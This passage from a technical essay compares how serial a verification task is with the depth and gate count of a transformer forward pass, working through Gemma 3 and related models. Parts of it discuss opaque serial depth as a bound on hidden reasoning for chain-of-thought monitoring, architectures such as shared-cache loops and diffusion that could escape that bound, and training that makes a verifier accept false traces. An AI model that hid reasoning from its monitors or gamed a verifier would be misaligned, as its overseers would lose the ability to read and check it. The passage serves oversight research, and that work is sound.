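4. If the chain gives only its conclusion, the grader succeeds only where a shallow solver would.

The second point is sound, since it describes a circuit that works. The third needs a qualification, because it should depend on how hard the step is to check, and checking a step may be much easier than producing it. For example, a model might search for a long time to find two factors of a large number, but a single multiplication confirms them. For the swap program, checking is no easier than producing, because each intermediate list has only 120 possible values and the argument about bare claims applies to every gap.

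The final AND is also an idealization. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), the reward for a trace is a weighted average of the scores for its claims. A trace with eight equally weighted claims can score 0.875 even if one is false. That may be a useful training signal, but a verifier that has to accept or reject the whole chain must reject any chain that contains a false step.

#### Steps that refer far back

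A full tableau for a million-step run can have 10^12 cells, so practical traces usually record only what changed. In the example, line 8 would read "place 3 now holds 1, place 5 now holds 3". To check it, the verifier has to find the previous entries for those two places, on lines 7 and 5. In a long program, they could be thousands of lines back.

The check can still run in parallel. *Pimp my fixpoint* (2026) describes a method in which an array of simple processors sorts all the memory records by address and then by time, so that each read lands next to the write it depends on. Neighbouring processors can then compare their records in constant parallel time. Sorting is in TC0, since a circuit can find each record's place by counting how many records should come before it. For a million records, that takes about 10^12 comparisons, all done at the same time. In cryptography, Setty and Thaler's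 *Twist and Shout* similarly separates the proof that a program's reads and writes were handled correctly from the rest of the proof that a processor ran properly.

Proofs have the same feature, because a step may combine a lemma from page 2 with an equation from page 40. The graph argument in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* checks only consecutive pairs of statements, which is not enough when a conclusion needs several premises. A verifier can still look up all the premises in parallel if the proof names them, but chains of references are harder to check. If step 90 relies on "the bound above", which relies on "the same constant as before", and so on, then following the chain is a form of graph connectivity, which Merrill and colleagues list among the problems probably outside TC0. The writer can avoid this problem by restating the value each time.

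#### Notation that takes work to read

The second point from He et al. assumes that the grader can tell what each step means, which can itself take serial work. Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, translates Boolean formulas into English sentences such as "either both true and it is not the case that false or false". Judging such a sentence is as hard as evaluating the formula, so if nesting is unlimited, a single line of a trace can contain a serial problem. But Wei notes that nesting in natural language rarely goes deeper than five levels, and a fixed number of levels needs only a fixed model depth. The difficulty is more likely to come up in machine-generated formulas.

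Notation can also add or remove serial work. Merrill and colleagues point out that their hardness result for chess depends on the two-square notation, and that standard notation may make tracking easier because it also names the piece.

Ambiguity creates a different problem. If 20 symbols in a proof each have two possible readings, and the choice for one affects the others, there are about a million combinations to consider. Developers can avoid this by fixing the format in advance. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* trains models to write structured traces. A program extracts claims from these traces by fixed rules and checks each claim against rules, solvers or other reference data. But the program covers only the types of claim its designers anticipated.

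#### Gaps that nobody has marked

Unmarked gaps in prose are the most serious difficulty for the argument. In a program trace, the program specifies the missing steps, so the verifier only has to carry them out. In a prose proof, the word "clearly" may stand for one inference or fifty, and the verifier has to search for them without knowing how many there are. If 100 inferences are possible at each point, a gap of three steps has a million candidate fillings and a gap of ten has 10^20. A failed search does not show that the step is wrong, because a longer derivation might exist.

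Some indirect evidence suggests that filling in the steps is harder than clearing up the notation. In *VeriLogic* (2026), a model translated logical reasoning problems into a formal language and then tried to prove them, with a verifier reporting the errors after each round. Over successive repairs, the pass rate rose from 58.0% to 99.6% for the translations, but only from 42.3% to 76.4% for the proofs. A proof can fail for reasons other than a gap, so these figures don't measure how many gaps prose proofs contain. They do suggest that an estimate should not assume a full trace just because the problem is stated precisely.

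So the number of written steps in a prose proof can't safely be used as the number of steps in the check. Unless a formal checker has accepted every inference, the estimate needs an assumed limit on the longest gap, and its conclusion holds only for proofs within that limit.

### Hard on some inputs or on most

A problem can be hard in the worst case and easy nearly all the time. He and colleagues separate the two with a quantity that they call the ceiling: the best accuracy that any circuit of depth d and size n^s can reach on inputs from a given source. They fix d and s first to rule out lookup tables. They then define three degrees of seriality:

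- A task is inherently serial if no shallow circuit family is right on every input.
- It is average-case serial if, for every fixed d and s, the ceiling stays below 1 by at least some constant once n is large enough.
- It is maximally serial if, for every fixed d and s, the ceiling falls to the accuracy of guessing, apart from a term that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

Word problems include an example of each. The ceilings below 1 depend on a slightly stronger form of TC0 ≠ NC1, in which shallow circuits fail at every sufficiently large length, not just at infinitely many lengths.

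| Word problem | Source of inputs | Guessing | Ceiling for long inputs | Highest degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 60 | Uniformly random | 1/60 | 1 | Not serial |
| A5 | Almost always at most three permutations that move anything | Varies | Close to 1 | Inherently serial |
| All permutations of five objects | Uniformly random | 1/120 | 1/60 | Average-case serial |
| A5 | Uniformly random | 1/60 | 1/60 | Maximally serial |

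In the second row, most inputs contain only a few permutations that move anything. A circuit can find these by counting, multiply them, and ignore the rest. It fails on the rare inputs that contain more of them, and these inputs make the task inherently serial but barely affect average accuracy. In the third row, counting the odd permutations shows whether the product is odd or even, which halves the number of candidates and doubles the chance of guessing correctly.

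Uniformly random lists in A5 offer no such shortcut, because any list can be disguised as a random one. We can insert a random permutation and its inverse between each pair of neighbours, multiply each into the entry beside it, and multiply the two ends of the list by random permutations as well. The new list is uniformly random, and anyone who knows the permutations at the two ends can recover the original product from the new one. A circuit that does even slightly better than guessing on random lists can therefore be run on many disguised copies of one difficult list, and a statistical comparison of the results gives the right answer.

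At a fixed length, this argument requires many copies of the circuit. For lists of 1,000 permutations and a circuit that beats guessing by one percentage point, He and colleagues' formula gives about 3 × 10^14 copies, partly because it uses a crude constant. To rule out that accuracy for every circuit with 10^26 gates, one would first have to prove that circuits with about 3 × 10^40 gates cannot solve every list exactly.

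The degrees also depend on numerical precision. At constant precision, where "shallow" means AC0, deciding whether a random string has an odd number of ones is already maximally serial, and the proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture.

Which degree matters depends on where the claims come from. Most lines in a real program may not change the relevant variables, as in the second row of the table, so a one-pass verifier could do well on ordinary runs of an inherently serial task. But someone who wants a false claim accepted can choose one of the rare hard inputs. Training against a verifier can have a similar effect without that intent, because it rewards traces that the verifier wrongly accepts and so makes them more common. An average error rate measured before training therefore does not carry over to the trained model's traces.

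## Convert a forward pass into gates and depth

How serial a check is makes up one half of an estimate. The other half is what a forward pass supplies: how many gates it contains when written out as a circuit, and how many of them come one after another. Anyone can work out both from a model's published dimensions:

1. Count the multiply-adds that use the model's weights.
2. Add the multiply-adds in attention, which grow with the square of the context length.
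3. Multiply the total by the number of gates in one multiply-add at the chosen number format.
4. For depth, replace each sum of n terms by a tree of additions with ⌈log2 n⌉ levels, and add up the levels along the longest path.

The worked example is Gemma 3 27B, which Google released in 2025. It is small by current standards, but its dimensions are public and two research groups have published depth calculations for its model family.

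### Multiply-adds in Gemma 3 27B

A multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Each token uses every weight in a layer's matrices once, so the layer does one multiply-add per weight for each token. A layer of this model works on vectors of 5,376 numbers. Its four attention matrices hold 66 million weights and its three feed-forward matrices hold 347 million. The 62 layers together hold 25.6 billion weights, which agrees with the count in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Scoring the 262,144 possible output tokens takes another 1.4 billion multiply-adds, but this is needed only at positions where the model has to produce a token.

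Attention multiplies computed numbers by each other. With 32 heads and 128 numbers per head, each pair of positions requires 4,096 multiply-adds for the scores and the same number for the weighted average of the values. Only ten of the 62 layers attend to the whole context, while the rest attend to the latest 1,024 tokens.

| Multiply-adds | One token at the end of a full context | All 128,000 tokens |
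|---|---|---|
| With weights | 2.7 × 10^10 | 3.3 × 10^15 |
| In attention | 1.1 × 10^10 | 0.7 × 10^15 |
| Total | 3.8 × 10^10 | 4.0 × 10^15 |

The middle column applies when the keys and values of earlier tokens are already in memory. A circuit that takes the text of a proof and outputs a verdict has to compute them, so the right-hand column applies to a one-pass verifier. Each token of chain of thought then adds roughly the amount in the middle column.

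Attention is less than a fifth of the total here. If the same design had a longer window, attention's share would exceed the weights' share at a little over 600,000 tokens.

### Gates in one multiply-add

Chip designers count gates because the count predicts a chip's area and power use. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (van Baalen, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) lists the number of two-input gates in each standard component. A full adder, which adds three bits, takes 7 gates, and a selector that picks one of two bits takes 3. *Towards Cheaper Inference in Deep Networks with Lower Bit-Width Accumulators* (2024) uses these figures to estimate the number of gates in a complete floating-point multiply-add.

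A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. For inputs with m mantissa bits, the multiplier takes

(m + 3)² + 7(m + 2)² + 3(m + 2)

gates. That is 694 for bf16, the 16-bit format of Gemma 3's published weights, which has seven mantissa bits. It is 319 for an 8-bit format with four mantissa bits, and 88 for a 4-bit format with one.

The multiplier is the smaller part of the unit. The rest aligns the product with the running total, adds the two and rescales the result. With a 32-bit total, the alignment shifter alone takes 828 gates. Narrower inputs therefore save fewer gates than one might expect, unless the running total is narrower too.

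| Inputs | What the figure covers | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | Complete multiply-add, 32-bit total | About 2,600 |
| FP8 | Complete multiply-add, 32-bit total | 2,208 |
| FP8 | Complete multiply-add, 16-bit total | 1,082 |
| FP4 | One of eight lanes, without the shared accumulator | About 380 |

The two FP8 figures come directly from the paper, and the bf16 figure comes from applying its formulas to bf16. The last row uses component counts from *MixFP4* (2026) of 14 full adders and about 30 selectors per lane, with 12 NAND gates per adder and 7 per selector. It leaves out the accumulator shared by all eight lanes. Lanes commonly share an accumulator, and *INT v.s. FP* (2025) likewise assigns each lane a share of one 32-bit accumulator.

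The gate count also depends on the choice of basic gate. A full adder takes 12 gates in the NAND count and 7 in van Baalen and colleagues' list, which counts an exclusive-or as three gates. It takes 5 if every function of two bits counts as one gate, as in Shannon's counting argument. Totals from different papers can therefore differ by a factor of two for the same hardware.

Formulas like these agree fairly well with synthesised circuits. Van Baalen and colleagues' rules give 88 gates for a 4-bit integer multiplier and 428 for an 8-bit one. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) reports results for such multipliers built by a design program, and these imply about 75 and 390 gates.

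### The total gate count

At 2,600 gates per multiply-add, Gemma 3 27B needs about 10^14 gates for one token at the end of a full context and about 10^19 for the whole context. FP8 with a 32-bit total lowers the whole-context count only to 9 × 10^18, and the FP4 lanes would lower it to 1.5 × 10^18.

These numbers are far larger than the gate count of any chip because a chip reuses each multiplier billions of times, while a loop-free circuit needs a separate copy for every multiply-add.

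The count leaves out functions such as the exponential in softmax. Attention computes 32 exponentials for every 8,192 multiply-adds, so even if each took ten times as many gates as a multiply-add, they would add only 4% to the attention part. The weights are constants, and a multiplier with one fixed input can omit many of its gates. The figure of 10^19 also ignores that saving.

The same arithmetic gives a rough ceiling for much larger models. A forward pass over a million tokens would take about 7 × 10^21 gates in bf16 for a model with a trillion weights, all active for every token, and 100 layers, each with full attention and vectors of 16,384 numbers. The limit of 10^26 used earlier for the lookup-table argument was therefore generous by a factor of more than 10,000. The pass would also be too small to contain the six-round table circuit for a million permutations, which needs 7 × 10^22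 AND gates.

### Depth in arithmetic operations

In a dot product of 5,376 terms, all the multiplications can happen at once. The products can then be summed in pairs, which takes 13 levels of addition because 2^13 is the first power of two above 5,376. Adding them one at a time would take thousands of steps. Because floating-point addition rounds, the two methods can give slightly different totals.

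Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this into a general method. They wanted to know how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing any of it down, because overseers often monitor models by reading their chain of thought. They call this quantity opaque serial depth and define it as the longest path of computation that passes through no readable intermediate output. Every token an ordinary transformer writes is readable, so its longest such path is a single forward pass.

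Their circuits carry whole numbers on the wires, all at the same fixed precision. A gate may do one of two things, and either adds one level:

- combine two numbers with an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger;
- apply a function to a single number, provided that the function consists of smooth (analytic) pieces.

The algorithm starts at a readable output and searches backwards through the network until it reaches another readable node. At each operation, it adds the operation's own depth to the greatest depth among its inputs. An operation that combines n numbers counts as log2 n levels of depth.

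The smallest example has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. A neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. These two steps take 2 levels. A neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by weights, adds the products in two levels and applies ReLU, which takes 4 levels in total. The output neuron does the same without ReLU, so it takes 3 levels. The depth of the whole network is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

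A Gemma layer takes longer to add up but works the same way. For a layer of the 27B model that attends to the whole context of T tokens, the parts are:

| Part of the layer | Levels |
|---|---|
| Four normalisations of the vector, 19 each | 76 |
| Attention | 55 + 2 log2 T |
| Feed-forward stage | 32 |
| Adding the results back to the vector, twice | 2 |
| Total | 165 + 2 log2 T |

The term with T appears twice because the softmax sums over all positions, and so does the weighted average of the values. In the other 52 layers, 1,024 takes the place of T, which gives 185 levels. Looking up the input token, the last normalisation and the output scores add 52. The whole pass comes to

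52 × 185 + 10 × (165 + 2 log2 T) + 52 = 11,322 + 20 log2 T.

At full context, log2 T rounds up to 17 and the depth is 11,662. Context length hardly affects the depth, since going from 1,000 tokens to 128,000 adds about 140 levels.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft these calculations from the models' code, then checked them by hand. They also wrote a program that computes a bound from a model's implementation in JAX, a programming library for neural networks.

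| Model | Layers | By hand | Automatic tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The tool overestimates by roughly 28% because it measures the depth of the code as written. If a program computes a six-term dot product and then adds a constant, the tool counts 4 levels for the dot product and 1 more for the constant. A person can see that seven numbers still fit into a three-level tree of additions, so the constant adds no depth. But the tool takes seconds, while the manual calculation takes hours.

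### A different set of gates

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity with more powerful gates. Each gate may compute any function that takes two 32-bit values and returns one. A circuit may have at most 10^26 gates, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues require its size to be polynomial in the number of parameters. Unlike a polynomial limit, a fixed limit has a definite meaning for a single model. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that 10^26 gates is about a million times more than current frontier models need.

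They also define readable outputs more precisely. The model must have learned to produce them by imitating human-readable material, the set of possible outputs must not have grown since, and nobody may have changed the model to treat them as another kind of data. A chain of thought still counts as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if the text becomes garbled. This definition makes it possible to calculate the depth before training starts.

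For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a context of S tokens, their approximation is

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 S⌉ + 17).

It assumes a feed-forward stage four times as wide as the vector, heads of about 128 numbers and attention over the whole context. For Gemma 3 27B it gives 62 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,332, less than half of 11,662.

Sheffield and colleagues calculated the bound for Gemma 3 1B in detail and got 1,954, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490. Comparing the two calculations for a single layer with a 512-token window shows where the difference comes from.

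| Part of the layer | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising the vector and adding results back | 70 | 6 |
| Computing queries, keys and values | 12 | 10 |
| Normalising and scaling queries and keys, encoding positions | 17 | 0 |
| Dot products of queries and keys | 9 | 9 |
| Softmax and average of the values | 21 | 13 |
| Combining the heads | 12 | 10 |
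| Feed-forward stage | 28 | 25 |
| Total | 169 | 73 |

Two of their savings depend on the gates. Gemma's numbers have 16 bits, so two of them fit on one 32-bit wire, and a gate in the first level of a sum can add four numbers instead of two. A gate can also multiply its inputs by fixed weights, add the products and apply ReLU in a single level, because the result is still a function of two values. In the matrix multiplications, these savings come to about 7 of the 96 levels.

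Most of the rest of the gap comes from reordering operations. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, and a circuit can compute that measure during the next matrix multiplication and divide afterwards. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' gates would allow much of this too, so the larger number mainly reflects a less optimised circuit, and only a small part of the gap comes from the difference between the two definitions.

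The figures are consistent. At 32 bits or fewer, and ignoring limits on size, the other definition allows every circuit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow, so 4,490 is a valid but looser bound there. But a ratio between two models means little unless both figures come from the same definition and equally careful optimisation.

Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model that has a readable chain of thought and a depth above 17,000. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth. There is little public evidence on closed models, but they quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computation graphs of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. Among open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect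 depth to grow by about 22% a year.

### Converting to logic gates and threshold gates

NC1 and TC0 measure depth in circuits whose wires carry single bits, so neither 11,662 nor 1,954 is a depth in that sense. Comparing a forward pass with a Boolean circuit for the check requires converting one of them.

#### Two-input gates

Floating-point addition needs the most depth. A fast design for 32-bit numbers takes about 60 levels: about 10 to compare the exponents, 10 to shift one mantissa into line, 13 to add, 10 to find the leading digit of the result, 10 to shift it back and 8 to round. A function of a single 32-bit number also fits within 60 levels, because a lookup table for it has about 37, although the table has about four billion rows.

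Multiplying 11,662 by 60 gives about 700,000 levels of two-input logic. A better design would cut this severalfold. Van Baalen and colleagues describe accumulators that add without rounding by storing the running total as a very wide fixed-point number. In that format, a row of full adders turns three numbers into two with the same sum in 3 levels, whatever their width. Twenty such steps reduce 5,376 numbers to two. The whole sum then takes about 150 levels, including conversion to fixed point and back, compared with about 800 for a tree 13 floating-point additions deep.

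These shallow designs need more gates than the 2,600 per multiply-add used for the size estimate. Van Baalen and colleagues chose components with few gates over components with few levels for their floating-point units. The smallest size and the smallest depth come from different circuits, so an estimate should not combine them.

#### Threshold gates

Threshold gates remove the logarithms from the depth, because they can compute any sum in 2 levels, however many terms it has. To find bit k of the sum of n whole numbers, counting from zero, we need only the lowest k + 1 bits of each number. Let T be the sum of those parts, which is less than n × 2^(k+1). The first level uses 2n − 1 threshold gates to test whether T is at least 2^k, 2 × 2^k, 3 × 2^k and so on. Bit k is 1 exactly when an odd number of these tests succeed. The tests that succeed are always those with the lowest thresholds, so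 a single gate in the second level can compute bit k by giving the tests, in order, alternating weights of +1 and −1.

Converting between floating and fixed point raises this to roughly 10 levels per sum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count 12 sums in series in a Gemma layer, so the 27B model has about 750 in all, or 7,500 levels. Products and functions of single numbers bring the total to the order of 10,000. That figure no longer depends on vector width or context length, and it makes concrete the statement that a forward pass is in TC0.

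Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d, would give a much smaller depth for 62 layers, but it relies on lookup tables for whole vectors. A Gemma 3 27B vector has 5,376 × 16 = 86,016 bits, so the table for one feed-forward stage would need 2^86,016 rows, far more than a limit of 10^26 gates allows.

| Gates allowed | Depth of Gemma 3 27B at full context |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic on whole numbers | 11,662 |
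| Any function of two 32-bit values | About 5,300 |
| Two-input logic gates | About 700,000, or several times less with fixed-point sums |
| Threshold gates | Order of 10,000 |

Each of Sheffield and colleagues' gates is a function of 64 bits, so a table of depth 3 can replace it directly, but the table may need up to 2^64 (about 2 × 10^19) AND gates. A level in their scheme can in principle do far more computation than a level of arithmetic, although the calculation for Gemma makes little use of this.

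### Depth that a model may not use

Every depth in this comparison is an upper bound. The definitions refer to the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network, and nobody knows how to find that circuit for a network of this size. Each calculation gives the depth of one circuit that works, but another might be much shallower, as the drop from 4,490 to 1,954 illustrates.

The bounds also don't measure what a model's layers have learned in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' tool uses only the model's architecture, so it returns the same depth whether the weights are trained, untrained or all zero. A model with all-zero weights ignores its input, so its true depth is zero.

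A large part of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth does little useful work. Sheffield and colleagues found that each of its 61 layers runs two repeated normalisations, each adding 100 levels, for a total of 12,200. Each normalisation takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it can hardly contribute to reasoning. Without these normalisations, the longest path is 25% shorter. Sheffield and colleagues regard counting such steps as a flaw in their definition and suggest excluding them case by case.

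An upper bound on a forward pass's depth can therefore rule out a check in one pass only if the check provably needs more depth than that, at that size and with the same gates. Needing less depth doesn't show that the model does the check. Comparing depth with the number of steps in a trace is also a mistake. A program with 50,000 swaps has more steps than Gemma 3 27B has levels, but multiplying the swaps in pairs takes only 16 rounds.

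### Experts, loops and diffusion

In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of gates depends on how the circuit handles routing. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 26 billion parameters that activates 3.8 billion for each token. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* reports that each layer has 128 experts, of which a token uses eight, plus one that all tokens share. On a chip, the other experts require no computation for that token. A circuit's wiring is fixed before the token's experts are selected, so the simplest circuit computes every expert at every position and discards most of the results. That raises the count per token from about 4 billion multiply-adds to about 25 billion. A circuit that sorts tokens by expert can avoid most of this increase.

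Mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than dense models of similar size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' tool gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Much of the difference is because the mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers instead of 48, and they also evaluated it at only 512 tokens.

The same tool can give the opposite impression. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports a depth of 21,235 for the Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for the larger dense Gemma 4 31B. The mixture-of-experts software sorts tokens into batches for each expert and then restores their order, and the tool counts the sorting as depth. Engels and colleagues explain that the sorting is only for efficiency and doesn't add to the true depth. Anyone using a figure from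 an automatic tool should check which operation dominates it.

Looped transformers run the same layers several times before producing a token. Repeating the whole pass k times multiplies the depth by k, so two loops over 60 layers are about as deep as 120 ordinary layers. This bound can fail if the loops share memory. MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, considers a model with ten loops and room to store keys and values from only five. The sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored, so the next token's first loop reads the result of the previous token's sixth. This chain can continue from token to token. The depth then grows with the length of the text, as in a recurrent network, and a calculation based on one token's loops is far too low.

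Text diffusion models write a block of tokens and revise all of it repeatedly. DiffusionGemma works on each 256-token block for up to 48 rounds, passing the draft text and a set of vectors from one round to the next. Engels and colleagues calculate a depth of 608,016 if those vectors count as opaque and 23,571 if they count as readable. They argue for the smaller figure because limiting each vector to its eight most probable tokens did not reduce the model's benchmark scores. Sheffield and colleagues classify the model as deep because nothing in its initial training tied those vectors to human-readable text.

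That dispute matters for oversight, but all the rounds count toward what a verifier can compute before its verdict, whether or not they are readable. The relevant bound is therefore the larger figure, or about a third of it in normal use, when the model stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

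## Fix the numerical precision

The number format changes the gate count of a forward pass, by a factor of about seven between bf16 and FP4 for Gemma 3 27B. It also changes the complexity class of the pass, which is AC0 if the number of bits stays constant as the input length n grows and TC0 if it grows with log n. With unlimited precision, a model could in principle do things that no computer can. Most of the difference comes from the step where an attention head adds up contributions from n tokens.

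### Bits and complexity classes

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved the AC0 bound for transformers that round to a constant number of bits after every arithmetic operation. They treat a running total as a machine whose states are the representable numbers and whose state is updated by each new term. Adding the same term to two totals and rounding the results never reverses their order. A machine with this property cannot cycle through states, so it cannot count modulo 2 or any other number, and AC0 circuits can simulate it.

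The depth of those circuits depends on the number of states. This number is a constant in the theorem, but a 16-bit format has 65,536 bit patterns and a 32-bit total has over four billion, so the proof is unlikely to give a useful depth for a real model.

Li and colleagues proved the TC0 bound for fixed-point numbers (which have no exponent) of about log n bits. They point out that in earlier TC0 proofs, all n terms are added exactly and rounded only once, at the end. Real programs round along the way, so the order of addition can change the result. In bf16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Li and colleagues left open whether floating-point transformers with log precision stay in TC0 if they round after every addition.

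More bits than that add little, since Chiang's proof already covers polynomially many. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, showed that transformers match circuit classes exactly when they receive polynomially many filler tokens as extra working space. If a logspace program can construct the model for each length, constant precision gives logspace-uniform AC0, while logarithmic and polynomial precision both give logspace-uniform TC0. The length of the vectors makes no difference, provided that each vector has at least on the order of log n bits in total, which it needs to tell n positions apart. A Gemma 3 27B vector has 86,016 bits, far more than the 17 needed to number 128,000 positions. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, had already proved the same AC0 and TC0 matches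 for vectors of logarithmic length. Their arithmetic clamps any number outside the representable range, as low-precision networks often do.

With unlimited precision, the infinitely many digits of a single weight could encode which Turing machines halt, as a non-uniform circuit family can. Early proofs that transformers can simulate every Turing machine needed infinite precision, as London and Kanade note. But precision matters much less when attention heads copy from a single position instead of averaging. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, the AC0 bound for such heads holds even with arbitrary rational numbers.

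### Uniform attention over n tokens

A head that attends uniformly gives each of n tokens the weight 1/n. Models can use uniform attention to count tokens or take a majority vote. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a head using p-bit floating-point numbers can give nonzero weight to at most 2^(2^p) tokens, so if p is below log log n, uniform weights all round to zero.

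The calculation for a real numerical format has to treat attention weights, running sums and stored values separately, because programs often use different formats for them. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) formalizes part of this distinction. It defines one transformer that stores numbers with constant precision but averages with more precise attention weights, and another that also rounds the weights.

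The table gives two limits for each format, assuming no scale factors. A weight rounds to zero when it is at most half the format's smallest positive number. A running total of ones stops growing when the gap to the next representable number reaches 2, because adding 1 then rounds back to the same total.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Weights of 1/n become zero at n = | Total of ones stops at |
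|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 10^45 | 16.8 million |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 2 × 10^40 | 256 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 34 million | 2,048 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 131,072 | 8 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 1,024 | 16 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Merrill and Sabharwal give limits about twice as high for fp16 and FP8 because they define the smallest number slightly differently.

#### Running sums

With 131,072 equally weighted tokens, each weight is exactly 2^-17. bf16 represents this weight without error, but if the program also keeps the running sum in bf16, the sum stops at 1/512 instead of reaching 1. A 32-bit running sum reaches exactly 1. Pairwise addition also gives exactly 1, even in bf16, because every partial sum is then a power of two. The failure therefore depends on both the order of addition and the width of the accumulator. Li and colleagues assume in their theorem that terms are added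 one at a time, and they leave sums arranged as a tree for later work.

#### Attention weights

A wider accumulator cannot correct rounding errors made in the attention weights before they are added. With uniform attention over 100,000 tokens, each weight should be 0.00001. E5M2 rounds this up to about 0.000015, so the weights add up to 1.53 instead of 1. E4M3 rounds them all to zero.

The program can avoid both problems by dividing once, after summing. Softmax implementations usually subtract the highest score before taking exponentials. If all scores are equal, every exponential is then 1, which even FP4 represents exactly. The program can count up to 16.8 million of these ones in a 32-bit total. Uniform attention over a million tokens is therefore possible with 4-bit weights, provided the sums use more bits.

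Unequal scores are harder. Suppose one token scores 7 points higher than a million others. If the top token has a weight of 1, each of the others has a weight of e^-7, or about 0.0009, and together they outweigh it by 912 to 1. E4M3 rounds each of these small weights to zero, and if this happens before the weights are summed, the top token's share rises from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying all weights by a scale factor before rounding would prevent this in E4M3. In FP4, any weight less than 1/24 of the largest rounds to zero even with the best scale factor.

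#### Stored values

The head's output also has to fit into the storage format, and whether it does depends on how the model encodes the information. For example, suppose 50,001 of 100,000 tokens vote in favour. If votes in favour count as 1 and votes against as 0, the average is 0.50001, which bf16 rounds to 0.5, the same value as a tie. If votes against count as −1 instead, the average is 0.00002, which bf16 stores with the right sign because floating-point numbers are much denser near zero. A model with 32-bit sums can therefore store the correct majority in a 16-bit format, even though that format could not store the exact count.

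### One length does not determine the class

At n = 10^6, log2 n is about 20, so log precision means 20 bits times some constant. A 16-bit format fits with a constant of 0.8, and a 32-bit format fits with 1.6. Both formats also fit the assumption of constant precision. The two assumptions differ only in how the format changes as n grows, so no measurement at a single length can show which is right. Assigning a model to a complexity class therefore requires assuming how its precision would change at other lengths.

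Recent practice supports assuming constant precision for stored numbers. Since GPT-3, log2 n has grown from 11 to 20 as context windows have lengthened, while developers have moved from 16-bit formats towards 8 and 4 bits. Running sums commonly have 32 bits, which is enough to count every token in any current window, so for counting at these lengths they behave as the log-precision model assumes.

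The constant in front of log n can be large enough to matter. One theoretical construction from 2024 encodes position i as the vector (i, 1, −i, −1), scaled to length one, and finds a token by taking the largest dot product. Brösamle and Eckstein tested the effect of rounding these vectors. In bf16, position 7 matches the code for position 6 better than its own. In fp32, the first such error is at position 61, and in 64-bit arithmetic it is at position 7,875.

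The dot product for the right position exceeds the one for its neighbour by only about 1/(2i⁴). Telling them apart takes roughly 4 log2 i + 1 bits of mantissa, or about 81 bits at position 1,000,000. The construction is valid under log precision, but no commonly used number format is precise enough to run it at that length.

### A construction that survives bf16

Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction, published in May 2026, avoids this by writing each position in binary, with one digit per coordinate of the vector. Longer contexts then need longer vectors and more layers, but hardly any more precision. In the first version of the construction, every stored activation is −1, 0 or 1, apart from some intermediate results of ±2. Its attention is "hardmax", meaning that each head averages over only the positions with the highest score.

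The next step replaces hardmax with ordinary softmax. Multiplying the queries and keys by c multiplies the gap between the highest score and the next one by c². If the gap after scaling is β, the softmax weights over n tokens differ from the hardmax weights by at most 2n × e^-β in total. With 128-dimensional heads and 65,536 tokens, a c of about 13.3 keeps this difference to at most 1/48.

Two theorems involve rounding. In the first, the model rounds its stored activations but computes attention weights exactly. Because the number format can represent the correct values, rounding can at most double an existing error, and a larger c compensates for that.

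The second theorem assumes that the attention weights are rounded too. A head that averages over three positions needs weights of 1/3, which no binary format represents exactly, and increasing c does not help. The construction therefore adds a small feed-forward network after each attention stage to move any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 back to that number. A standard layer has only one feed-forward stage, so each original layer becomes two.

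Brösamle and Eckstein put the dimensions of GPT-3 into both theorems: 96 layers, vectors of 12,288 numbers and heads of 128.

| | Activations rounded | Attention weights rounded as well |
|---|---|---|
| Layers needed for r-bit positions | 8 + 2.5r | 16 + 5r |
| Largest r that fits | 32 | 16 |
| Longest context | 4.3 billion tokens | 65,536 tokens |

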